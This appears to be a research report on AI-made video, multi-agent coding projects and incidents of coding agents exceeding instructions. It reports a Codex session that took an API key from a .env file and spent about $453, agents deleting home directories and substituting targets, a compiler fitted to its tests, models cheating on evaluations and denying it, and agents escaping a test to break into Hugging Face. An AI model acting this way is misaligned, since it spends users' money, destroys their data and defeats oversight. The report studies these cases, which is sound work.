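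Makers of longer films have found ways to limit drift. claudia.gallery's *Claudia, the character* documents the singer of ten music videos made with Claude between September and November. It provides a fixed description to paste into image prompts, covering her black bob with one clay-orange streak and her star-shaped clip. Her head is supposed to stay the same from film to film, though her clothes change. A mood board helps keep a film's colours and lighting consistent.

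Willison (2026) makes the general case for drawing with code in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*. An image model's output is flat, so a user can describe a change but can't select one element and move it. Zooming in reveals small glitches, and the lettering is less consistent than a real font. Willison's example is a poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot, that Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew in code. The first version needed work, and some of the text didn't fit its box, but he could ask for repairs without risking the rest of the poster or make them himself in a drawing program.

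He used to think Anthropic's lack of an image model was a serious gap, but changed his mind as Claude got better at visual design through code. His argument is about posters, diagrams and game graphics. His point about consistency applies even more strongly to animation, where an object has to look like the same object across hundreds of frames.

Image models still have advantages over code. Willison acknowledges that they are better at photorealism, and says the newer ones can competently edit a picture while preserving its details. The autumn films in crayon, ink and watercolour styles show that code is less restricted than it used to be, but those users could let Claude choose a version of the style that it could draw well. A recreation has to match the original, and an image model can use a still from it as a reference.

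anabology's mixture of the two methods needs far fewer pictures. DoNews mentions several hundred images for a film of more than five minutes, which is probably one or two a second, against Anant's 11. Code can slide a picture, enlarge it or fade it out. It can't easily make a painted character turn around, because the picture contains no back of the head. If Anant's original was full of characters moving in that way, generating most frames separately was a reasonable choice. If it was mostly flat shapes and captions, drawing it in code would have been cheaper and steadier.

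### How typical the good videos are

Karo, who writes the newsletter *Product with Attitude*, ran an informal trial that gives a better idea of ordinary results. On 30 September she invited other writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, to give Opus 5.5 the prompt "Generate a 15-second motion video about", followed by the name and address of their publication. She asked them to change nothing else and to rate how satisfied they were with the result.

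Karo, MacLellan and colleagues (2026) report 21 scores in *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*. The scores ranged from 0 (one person) to 10 (two people), with a median of 6 and a mean of 5.36. Six people gave 8 or more, nine gave between 4 and 7, and six gave 3 or less. One participant, Anna Levitt, raised her score from 5 to 7.5 after revising her video. Karo concludes that a vague prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video, which seems right.

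The scores are weaker evidence about the average user. The participants volunteered, and people who answer an AI newsletter's challenge are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI and better at using it than most. The test also varied between participants, because some had saved skills and brand information that Claude could use, and some answered its questions along the way. This probably raised the average. But Karo had promised to credit everyone who took part, which gave people a reason to report bad results as well as good ones, so the trial is more informative than a collection of videos people chose to show off.

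Participants also scored their own videos, each on a private scale, so somebody who expected a mess might give 8 to a video that a more demanding writer would give 4. Three of the article's listed authors gave their own videos 8, 9.5 and 10, and no outside judge scored any of them. With only 21 scores spread so widely, the mean could easily be off by a point in either direction even if the participants had been chosen at random.

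Viral posts are worse evidence because people choose them for their quality. Someone who saw only the two videos that scored 10 would think Opus 5.5 did the task perfectly every time. Posting only the best of several attempts has the same effect. If every attempt had a 6 in 21 chance of scoring 8 or more, a user who made five videos and posted the best would post one that good about 81% of the time. This calculation treats the differences between scores as luck, although some of them came from the users. Lumina admitted to running the prompt several times and posting the best result. Most people don't say how many attempts they made.

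People then select again when they repost videos or report on them. Musk shared anabology's film, and Chinese outlets covered the most striking videos they could find, including two by Chetaslua. Most failures are never published. Drain's project began with an impressive comparison of films directed by Fable and by Opus. After using the tools, Drain decided that such results were possible but that Fable wasn't a dramatically better director, and called the comparison "at least somewhat fake".

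Anant's account may have gone through a different kind of selection. The 161 sessions gave people a reason to share it whether or not the video was good. He would have had much less to report if Claude Code had asked before starting Codex, or had used it for three pictures.

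## Projects divided among many agent sessions

Anant's 161 sessions were a lot for a one-minute video, but other people ran far more in 2026. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that in September researchers had around 950 AI agents search a massive DNA database. In February, a researcher at Anthropic had used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions to write a single program. He published enough detail to show how so many sessions can work on one job and where they interfere with each other.

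### A compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

Nicholas Carlini wanted to find out what Claude could barely manage, so he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run, and this one had to be able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked for two weeks, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long.

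No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by creating a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result back and removed its text file. Two agents had often changed the same lines, and Claude resolved these conflicts itself. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes for later sessions. He also gave some of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicated code or writing documentation.

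He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that Claude will work on whatever problem the tests define, so a faulty test leads it to work on the wrong one. He collected existing test suites for compilers and added new tests when he saw new kinds of mistakes. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

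Parts of the test design compensated for the model's weaknesses. Test output had to be short because thousands of lines would fill a session's context window. Claude couldn't tell the time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each agent, so an agent could notice when it had broken something.

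This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. But the Linux kernel was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it broke, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files, although they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but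 failed together.

The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, and it can compile and run the game Doom. But for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, it produced over 60 kilobytes of code, more than the 32 Linux allows, so it calls GCC for that step instead. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke something else.

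Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, read the published code and, in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team early in a project. Several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than making a compiler that works in general, and he expected it to do badly on programs unlike those in the tests. Opus 4.6 was several releases old by October, so these faults are poor evidence about the model Anant used, though stronger models also risk fitting their work to the tests.

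### Which tasks divide well

Carlini's agents made progress when the parts of the job were nearly independent and each could be checked. A vague task meets neither condition. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani contrasts "Build me an app", which wastes tokens while the agents flail, with a request for five clearly defined functions that follow a written specification.

Developers usually keep sessions independent by giving each one a separate part of the project or its own copy of the code. Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, describes building a piece of software in 78 hours with seven sessions assigned to separate areas, such as the user accounts, the visible pages and the servers. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, gives every session its own working copy of the code so several can change the same product at once. Separate copies stop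 sessions from overwriting each other's files but don't ensure that the parts work together.

Checking is harder to divide because much of it falls to one person. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a course for Claude Code users, recommends starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while the user can keep up with reviewing them. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 hours of his own time on the 78-hour project. In *Thirty agents, one pair of eyes*, Cockayne (2026) had an extra agent coordinate the others but still became the bottleneck. By that agent's rough count, coordination used about 11% of all his tokens over two weeks in October, much of it to work out which sessions were waiting for him.

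The difficulty in dividing an animation among sessions is that frames have to match their neighbours. A session can draw frame 300 without waiting for frame 200, and because every frame is its own file, sessions don't overwrite each other's work. But at an average of 4.3 frames a session, the video could have up to 160 places where one session's work meets another's, or about two and a half per second. Git reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but not when a scarf turns from red to orange between two frames.

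The website that Rieseberg made with roughly 60 threads was also visual work, but it was easier to divide. It shows a room with a collection of video tapes, which can differ in appearance more than neighbouring frames of a video can. Claude put each tape in its own file with the same fixed structure, so that different threads could work on different tapes. The threads also shared a memory in which Claude recorded Rieseberg's decisions.

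A person or a model has to look at the pictures to judge whether they are right, because no automatic test can settle that. A program can confirm that a frame exists, has the correct size and isn't blank. Because Anant wanted a copy, a program could also have measured how closely each frame resembled the original, which would have given the original video a role a bit like GCC's. But that measure is crude, because a perfect fox a few pixels too far left may score worse than a fox in the right place with the wrong face. An agent that worked to raise the score could end up with the compiler's problem.

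In August, Simon Willison gave Codex a four-year-old description, written by an early language model, of a game about thieving raccoons. He used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode that relies heavily on sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. According to *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026), Codex worked for 52 minutes and made the textures with gpt-image-2. The player has to rescue two other raccoons in a museum so that all three can stand on each other's shoulders and steal a golden sardine. Willison thought the game was much better than the version he had got from Claude Fable 5.

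Every raccoon had a giant eyeball floating over its head. The main character's was about four times as big as its body. Codex had reviewed screenshots during the work but missed the errors. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then told Codex to fix them, and it did.

That is one mistake in one game, and newer models may be more careful. Still, a slight change in a scarf is much harder to spot than a giant eyeball, and both frames may look fine until someone compares them. An agent checking Anant's video would have needed to look at neighbouring frames together, especially where one session's batch ended and the next began.

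Agents often check only a sample. In *I Edited This Video 100% With Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who ran three or four Codex sessions describes writing a script that rendered only certain frames for Codex to review. This saved a lot of time, though the user was still learning how best to do it. A sample can catch a missing caption or a badly placed title, but it will skip most of the joins between batches. HyperFrames argues more broadly in *Our harness beats Claude Code* (2026) that models can already produce video by writing code but have more trouble understanding and editing it. HyperFrames sells a tool for this, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty.

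A person has a large advantage here. Anant could watch the whole video in 63 seconds and see any flicker at once. Other people with many agents have also checked the results themselves. Rieseberg's room was recognizable in its second draft, 39 minutes after he first described it, but he went through roughly 60 versions before publishing it. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes a game built by agents on several computers. Corwin accepts about eight sets of changes a day and plays the game for an hour each night.

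### What a session count measures

A session count doesn't measure effort, because a session can contain one turn or hundreds, and turns vary widely in length. A turn is the work Claude Code does between messages from its user. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic figures showing that the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

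The same job can also use very different numbers of sessions. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, researchers asked Claude to design proteins that bind to a set of targets. In one arrangement, a single session worked on all the targets for 48 hours. In another, each target had its own session, and the sessions ran in parallel. The second arrangement used more sessions, although the researchers didn't request any more proteins.

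Helpers make sessions harder to count. Anthropic distinguishes sub-agents, which work inside one session, from the members of an agent team, which are separate copies of Claude Code with their own working memories. A job with 20 helpers could count as one session or as 21, depending on which kind they are. Willison's game counts as one session, however many sub-agents Codex used.

| Project | Sessions | Working time | Cost at API prices | Who or what checked the result |
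|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Nearly 2,000 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Automatic tests |
| Raccoon game | 1, with sub-agents | 52 minutes | $23.28 (estimate) | Codex, then Willison |
| Rieseberg's website | Roughly 60 | Unknown | Unknown | Claude, then Rieseberg |
| Protein design, all targets together | 1 for each model tested | 48 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anant's video | 161 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

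An average session on the compiler cost about $10 and, if all 16 agents worked around the clock, lasted about 2.7 hours. Willison's single session was shorter but would have cost more than twice as much if he hadn't had a subscription. These figures are a very poor guide to Anant's costs, because 161 sessions would come to about $1,600 at the compiler's average, about $3,700 at the raccoon game's price, and about $24 at the price of small bug fixes.

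Counts of commits (saved sets of changes) have the same problem. Groth's products received 5,001 commits in two weeks after he put Claude in charge of coordinating the work. One of them, Backdrop, received 2,028, compared with 363 between January and early September. He probably did get a great deal done, but he mentions that he used to work for a day or more before saving a commit, so part of the increase comes from dividing the work into smaller pieces.

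Anant's count of 161 sessions has the same weakness, because it mostly reflects how Claude Code divided the job and how often it had to start again. Claude Code could have asked for 700 frames in 70 sessions of ten or in 700 sessions of one. A session that crashed after three seconds would count as much as one that drew a dozen good pictures, and an agent that had to repeat half its batches would have a higher count than one that got them right the first time. The count does show that Claude Code could keep a long job going, but by October that was no longer unusual.

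### When the sessions belong to another company's agent

Carlini used only Claude Code sessions, while Anant mixed two companies' products. The best-documented comparison to Anant's project is Hive, a free tool by the programmer Chris Gmyr. *I Built Hive to Run Claude Code and Codex Workers* (Gmyr, 2026) describes one lead session that plans a job and hands parts of it to other sessions, which can be either Claude Code or Codex. For one release of Hive, Codex and Claude sessions each built five of the ten sets of changes, and a Claude session reviewed them all.

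Claude Code and Codex are billed separately, and Gmyr deliberately uses this to spread work across two usage allowances. A user who hasn't planned for this and watches only the Claude allowance could miss most of the cost. Reaching one company's limit also wouldn't stop the other company's agent.

Instructions don't automatically carry over either. Claude Code and Codex each load their own settings and standing instructions, so Hive has to insert the right ones into both. If Anant had told Claude Code never to put text in a picture, the Codex sessions would have received that rule only if Claude Code repeated it in each request or saved it where Codex would read it.

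The records also end up in two places. Claude Code lets sessions on the same computer message each other, but only if they are Claude sessions. Gmyr therefore keeps plans, tasks and comments in one database that both companies' agents can use. When a session finishes, it leaves a note there listing the files it changed, the tests it ran, the decisions it made and any remaining risks. Each session also runs in a window where Gmyr can watch it and type to it.

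Plain `codex exec` has no shared database. If Anant found a bad frame and wanted to know what had gone wrong, he would have to search Claude Code's record for the session that made it, then find that session among 161 Codex records to see the request Codex sent to the image model. If Claude Code hadn't recorded which session made which frame, he might have to match frames to sessions by the time each file was saved.

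## User reports of agents going beyond what they were asked

Suppose Anant asked Claude Code to recreate the video and never mentioned Codex. This is the hardest version of the case to judge.

### Does an installed program come with permission?

There is a good case that Claude Code had permission. Anant gave it a goal and left the method open. He had installed Codex and logged in, and he had let Claude Code run commands, either by approving them or by choosing a setting that didn't ask. Users rarely name every tool they want an agent to use. Hardly anyone would object if Claude Code joined the frames with FFmpeg without being told to, and an agent that asked about every program would be tedious to use.

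But FFmpeg is a poor comparison because it is free, runs entirely on the user's computer, and needs no account. Codex uses up a paid allowance and sends its material to OpenAI. Having a program installed is decent evidence that the user doesn't mind it running, but much weaker evidence of how much of the account's allowance another program may use.

The stored login has the same problem. People stay logged in to Codex for convenience, and most have never considered whether Claude Code might use the login too. The login still works when Claude Code uses it for something the user didn't intend. The number of sessions also matters. In June 2026, OpenAI described the $20 Plus plan as suited to "a few focused coding sessions each week". By that description, 161 sessions is most of a year's use, although sessions that each make four or five pictures are probably much shorter than the ones OpenAI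 had in mind.

On balance, trying Codex was good initiative, but starting 161 sessions without telling Anant, if that is what happened, was overreach. He could have answered a question in a few seconds, and a wrong guess could have used up days of his allowance. Claude Code would have known early on that it needed hundreds of pictures, probably while Anant was still at the keyboard. The best objection to asking is that people give agents long jobs so they can walk away, and a question asked at midnight stops the work until morning. But if Anant had already left, Claude Code could have drawn a rough version in code while it waited for his answer.

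A single Codex session uses little of the user's allowance and shows whether Codex can do the job at all, so Claude Code needs no more permission to run one than to read the help text. It can then estimate how much the other 160 would use, which makes its later question to the user more useful. No particular number of sessions marks the point where it has to ask, and the share of the allowance they would use is a better guide.

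The whole job might cost about $32 at API prices, and some users would much rather pay that extra money than use up a flat subscription's allowance and lose Codex for a week before a deadline. The bigger worry is that metered charges can keep growing. An agent should therefore ask before any metered use that could become large, and before using most of a flat allowance.

If the original video was public, sending stills from it to OpenAI did not reduce Anant's privacy. A family recording or a client's unreleased film would be different, even for a user who already has an OpenAI account, because people often keep certain projects away from certain companies. Another company's agent may also send more than the task needs. In July, Willison described complaints that xAI's coding agent could upload the entire folder it was started in. One user who started it in his home directory reported that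 it uploaded his SSH keys (which give access to other computers), password database and photos. xAI turned the feature off and promised to delete the data. There is no sign that Codex did anything like this to Anant, but Claude Code would have had to consider what else was in the folder.

Asking once at the start would remove most of these problems, provided the question includes the scale, as in "Can I use about 160 Codex sessions, which may use up your weekly allowance?" A user who says yes to "Can I use Codex for some of the pictures?" hasn't clearly agreed to 161 sessions.

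Users can also give permission in advance. Willison told Claude Code to pass coding tasks to cheaper models and use its own judgement in choosing them, and Claude saved this as a standing instruction. For another project, he told it to test its work with the OpenAI API key on the machine. Both permissions were broad, but he had chosen which resource Claude could use. The instruction about cheaper models wouldn't cover a Codex subscription, because Claude had recorded it as a rule about smaller Claude models.

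### The session that spent $453

In mid-July 2026, a user split the analysis of a large collection of images and videos among ten Codex sessions, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a ChatGPT subscription. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what one of the sessions did.

Each session's brief included an instruction to keep working until its batch was complete and a list of prohibitions, including one against using the ChatGPT website. The brief didn't mention the metered API. dev112 hadn't planned to use it, so he didn't think to forbid it.

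By his account, the session reached the subscription's usage limit, and Codex displayed a notice to buy credits or try again on 25 July. The session then wrote four programs that sent the work to OpenAI's metered API, and another to check the results. It took the API key from the `.env` file that dev112's own application used. The file was a few levels above the session's folder, he said in a later correction. Before sending anything, the session checked that it could find OpenAI's server. The programs could also use Google's Gemini, whose key was in the same file, and Google charged him as well.

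On 19 July the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. OpenAI charged his card automatically three times, for a total of $329.25. He had set a monthly spending limit of $600, but his bill for July was $812.47. He can't say how much of the Google bill came from the session because his application used the same key.

dev112 found out from the billing page. Codex's own request log contained none of these calls, because separate programs had made them. As far as Codex had recorded, the session had run some scripts.

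He had expected Codex to ask before spending money because, in his experience, Claude Code, his main agent, always did so or found a free alternative. He had assumed that all agents did this, and he blames himself for trusting Codex because of how another product behaved. (He mentions years of experience, but Claude Code was only about 17 months old.) Claude Code's rules don't guarantee this behaviour, since auto mode lets it use keys from a `.env` file.

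The line numbers he gives from the session's transcript don't fit his account. They put the first metered program at the very beginning, the server check near line 1,100 and the usage-limit notice at the very end, after line 4,430, so the session seems to have been using the metered API before the notice appeared. It may have hit an earlier limit, or the transcript may be out of order. If neither is true, the limit didn't cause the switch, and telling the session to stop at the limit wouldn't have prevented it.

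The session's permissions are also unclear. dev112 writes that its actions were within a coding agent's default capabilities, but OpenAI's documented defaults deny network access to the commands Codex runs. He had probably loosened them, or the sandbox didn't work as documented on his Windows computer.

Other forum users disagreed about who was to blame. One called it user error and compared the key to one left under a rug. Another found the session "encouragingly inventive". One reply said Codex had treated access to a billable key as authority to spend. dev112 agreed, and distinguished between changing methods and changing who pays. He wants an agent to try another way of connecting to GitHub if one fails, because that costs nothing. He doesn't mind an agent spending money, as long as the agent isn't the one deciding to.

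The same user suggested that Codex should ask before it moves to metered use, and that each approval should cover a limited amount. dev112 liked the idea but pointed out that asking for approval inside Codex wouldn't stop a separate program that already had the key. Stopping such a program requires a hard limit on the key, or a key the agent can't read. He now tells his agents not to use metered APIs or any other paid service, and to save their progress and stop when they reach a limit.

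OpenAI support first confirmed that it bills such calls as API use, separately from the subscription, and asked for example requests. A specialist then closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use, before dev112 could send his evidence. He opened a second case with invoices and transcript excerpts. Support replied by email and directed him to the support chat, where the automated assistant wouldn't transfer him to a person. After he posted about the case, OpenAI staff apologised in the thread, said a team had responded to his case and offered to share details after a review. They later closed the thread because internal teams were already investigating. Neither message explained why the session had acted as it did.

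Prohibitions are a weak safeguard because users can only forbid what they have thought of. Anant could have written a careful list and still left out Codex. Users can avoid this problem by naming the permitted tools and accounts and telling the agent to ask about anything else.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and users soon reported that it was deleting their files. In the best-known case, the investor Matt Shumer lost nearly everything in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he had given Codex a cleanup task, and one of its sub-agents ran a command that would delete his entire home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of the files were already gone.

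A few days later, the developer Bruno Lemos lost his production database, which held his application's live data. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had only wanted a small set of test data to try out his application locally. Codex made the data and ran the tests, then began cleaning up without being asked. Lemos had made a backup an hour earlier.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, explained the deletions on 16 July in a statement that Willison reproduced. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", most of which involved full-access mode with both the sandbox and auto-review off. GPT-5.6 tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory.

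The change to `$HOME` may have applied to one command but not to the later cleanup command. This fits Shumer's case well. It doesn't obviously explain how Lemos lost a database, so there may have been more than one problem.

Full-access mode removed the usual barriers, including the sandbox that should have stopped Codex from deleting a home directory, but it didn't cause the mistake. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that all the deletions reported by 20 July had happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. Users had chosen that mode, which makes them partly responsible, though OpenAI accepted that the deletions shouldn't have happened even there. It promised extra safeguards and said it would steer more users towards safer modes. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse settings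 such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions and added safety training.

Shumer's agent probably went beyond his request by accident. It was trying to delete something temporary and got the location wrong. A case from OpenAI's own testing is closer to Anant's. 鹭羽 writes that a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it picked 5, 6 and 7, stopped the work running on them and deleted their working folders. It stopped only when the user objected, and admitted that unsaved work might be gone.

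According to 鹭羽, OpenAI explained that the model interpreted instructions too loosely and assumed it could substitute targets unless expressly forbidden to. dev112's session did much the same when it moved to an API that his brief hadn't mentioned. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, instructions urging the model to be especially persistent make the problem worse. dev112 had told his sessions to keep going until they finished.

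### One user's comparison of Claude and Codex

In August, after a week of using Codex more than Claude, the programmer Lucian Ghinda had the impression that Claude oversteps more, nearly the opposite of what these cases might suggest. In *Quick impressions*, Ghinda (2026) writes that Claude tries to go beyond the request by guessing what the user might want and doing it, while Codex does what he tells it and stops "at the first sign that it might be done".

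His examples are mostly about code. When he gave both agents the same requirement and documents, Claude's solution was more complex than Codex's but handled more cases. Claude also tended to add abstractions that Codex left out. With Jira, a program for tracking tasks, Codex kept switching between the browser and the command line, while Claude more readily worked the way he had wanted in earlier sessions.

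If Ghinda is right about Claude, starting Codex to finish a video would be typical behavior. But he calls his impressions "quick and very personal", and his comparison with Codex was uneven because he had built up more skills for Claude in past sessions and hadn't copied them all to Codex, so Claude had more information about what he liked. Some of what he took for initiative may have come from his own saved instructions.

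Ghinda and dev112 could also both be right, because an agent can write more code than its user wanted and still ask before spending money. Both habits are relevant to using Codex to make pictures, which is an inventive way to finish the job and also spends from somebody's account.

### What user reports can show

A detailed report can prove that something is possible and help explain how it happened. dev112's report is unusually good because he has billing records, which don't depend on his memory, and a transcript that other people can question. Anyone running an agent near live API keys has a good reason to move them, however common this is. Anant's account contains much less, but if it is accurate, it shows that Claude Code can choose Codex and keep using it through a long job.

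Reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. Readers of Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) drew opposite conclusions from the same few cases. Sottiaux had called the deletions extremely rare, but one reader replied that they couldn't be, because most victims never post about it. Another thought there would be far more reports if average users were at risk.

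Neither argument works without knowing what share of victims post and how many people could have been affected. If five people reported deletions and one victim in a hundred posts, there were 500 victims, or one in 40,000 of the 20 million active users Codex had in August. If only 5% of those users turned on full access, the rate among them would be one in 2,000. If half of all victims post, there were only ten, and the rate among full-access users would be one in 100,000. Only the 20 million is a real figure, but the example shows that the same five reports could fit rates that differ by a factor of 50.

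Repeated coverage can make a few cases look like many. Shumer's post had millions of views, and the AI Incident Database lists four press reports under his case. The OECD's database entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also covers the July reports, with a summary written by AI. These entries are useful for finding cases, but the multiple reports of Shumer's loss count as one case.

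Comparing products is harder still, because a product with more users will produce more reports at the same rate of failure. So will one whose users often turn off the safeguards or give it riskier work. News coverage of a newly released model deleting an investor's files also leads people who have lost files in the same way to recognise the problem and post about it. Lemos wrote that this had never happened to him with any other model, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, but his experience can't establish that other models are safer.

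There are similar reports about other models and products. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum thread from March, a user of an earlier OpenAI model reports asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project and losing 700 gigabytes from across the drive. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac because, according to a message from Claude quoted by Willison, the deletion command accidentally included the home directory. Docker, a software company, describes a case from early 2026 in which a user gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted 15 years of family photos. The two Anthropic cases show that not every user shared dev112's experience of an Anthropic product that always asked.

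Companies can check user reports against their own records, which users can't do. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes the Codex team's investigation of complaints about an earlier model. The team confirmed that Codex sometimes deleted and re-created files when an edit failed, which could cause problems if something interrupted it halfway. Users had also complained that Codex was getting slower. OpenAI's measurements showed that it had become faster overall, although in a few cases it was retrying tasks with longer time limits.

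OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product works, so its conclusions also need some caution. For the July deletions, "extremely rarely" would be much more informative alongside the number of full-access sessions. For Anant's case, the useful figure would be how often Claude Code starts another company's agent without asking when one is available and would help. Striking stories can't provide that figure, because people don't post about the times Claude Code found Codex and didn't use it.

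## Tests of whether agents stay within their instructions

Controlled tests can show how often agents misbehave, because the testers count every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong. In 2026 several groups measured misbehavior similar to that in Anant's case, such as crossing a stated limit or cheating on a task. Tests of Claude are the most relevant, because Claude decided to start Codex. Tests of OpenAI's models address the narrower question of whether a running Codex session keeps to its task and reports honestly.

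### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the models Anant could have used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as "much less likely than recent models" to cross the boundaries people set for it or take actions that are hard to reverse.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. People write short descriptions of tricky situations. One model, the investigator, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and a second model judges how the tested model behaved. The investigator can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's audit of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 situations, with scores on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus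 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic had also widened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

This is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 is more careful than the models before it. It is less relevant to Anant's case, because he may not have set any boundary that covered Codex.

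Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also covers tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. Its summary mostly concerns people with bad intentions. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, at least as well as Opus 5. Asking for a cartoon is harmless and nobody was attacking Anant's computer, so neither result is very relevant here.

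METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also examined Opus 5.5 before its release. It looked at whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), so its work can't confirm Anthropic's audit.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes, shows older Claude models improving on one related test, which measures destructive actions. The failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The problem hadn't gone away by the summer, though. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its study of the model's internal workings suggested that Mythos 5 recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, explaining the rules more clearly would solve only part of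 the problem.

### Government tests with hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

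This is similar to Anant's case, since the model had a goal, could reach something outside the task and used it. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to video projects, because a hacking task invites aggressive methods, Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and touching a stranger's systems is much worse than running a program the user installed himself.

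AISI had also published a broader comparison of five models in July. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the scope of its task or broke the rules to reach its goal, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking a system that wasn't the target. All five models cheated. 凤凰网科技 gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the $453 case, cheated in 12.6% of its runs.

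Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on one test and 7.8% on another. The tests counted different things, so both figures could be right.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models also wouldn't admit to cheating when the testers asked them. A user who wants to know what an agent did should therefore check the records as well as ask the agent.

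### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether the model stays within its limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, exceeded its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

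Impossible tasks are a sensible test because an agent that can't succeed within its limits has the strongest reason to exceed them. Claude Code may have faced a mild version of this problem if it couldn't match Anant's original by drawing in code.

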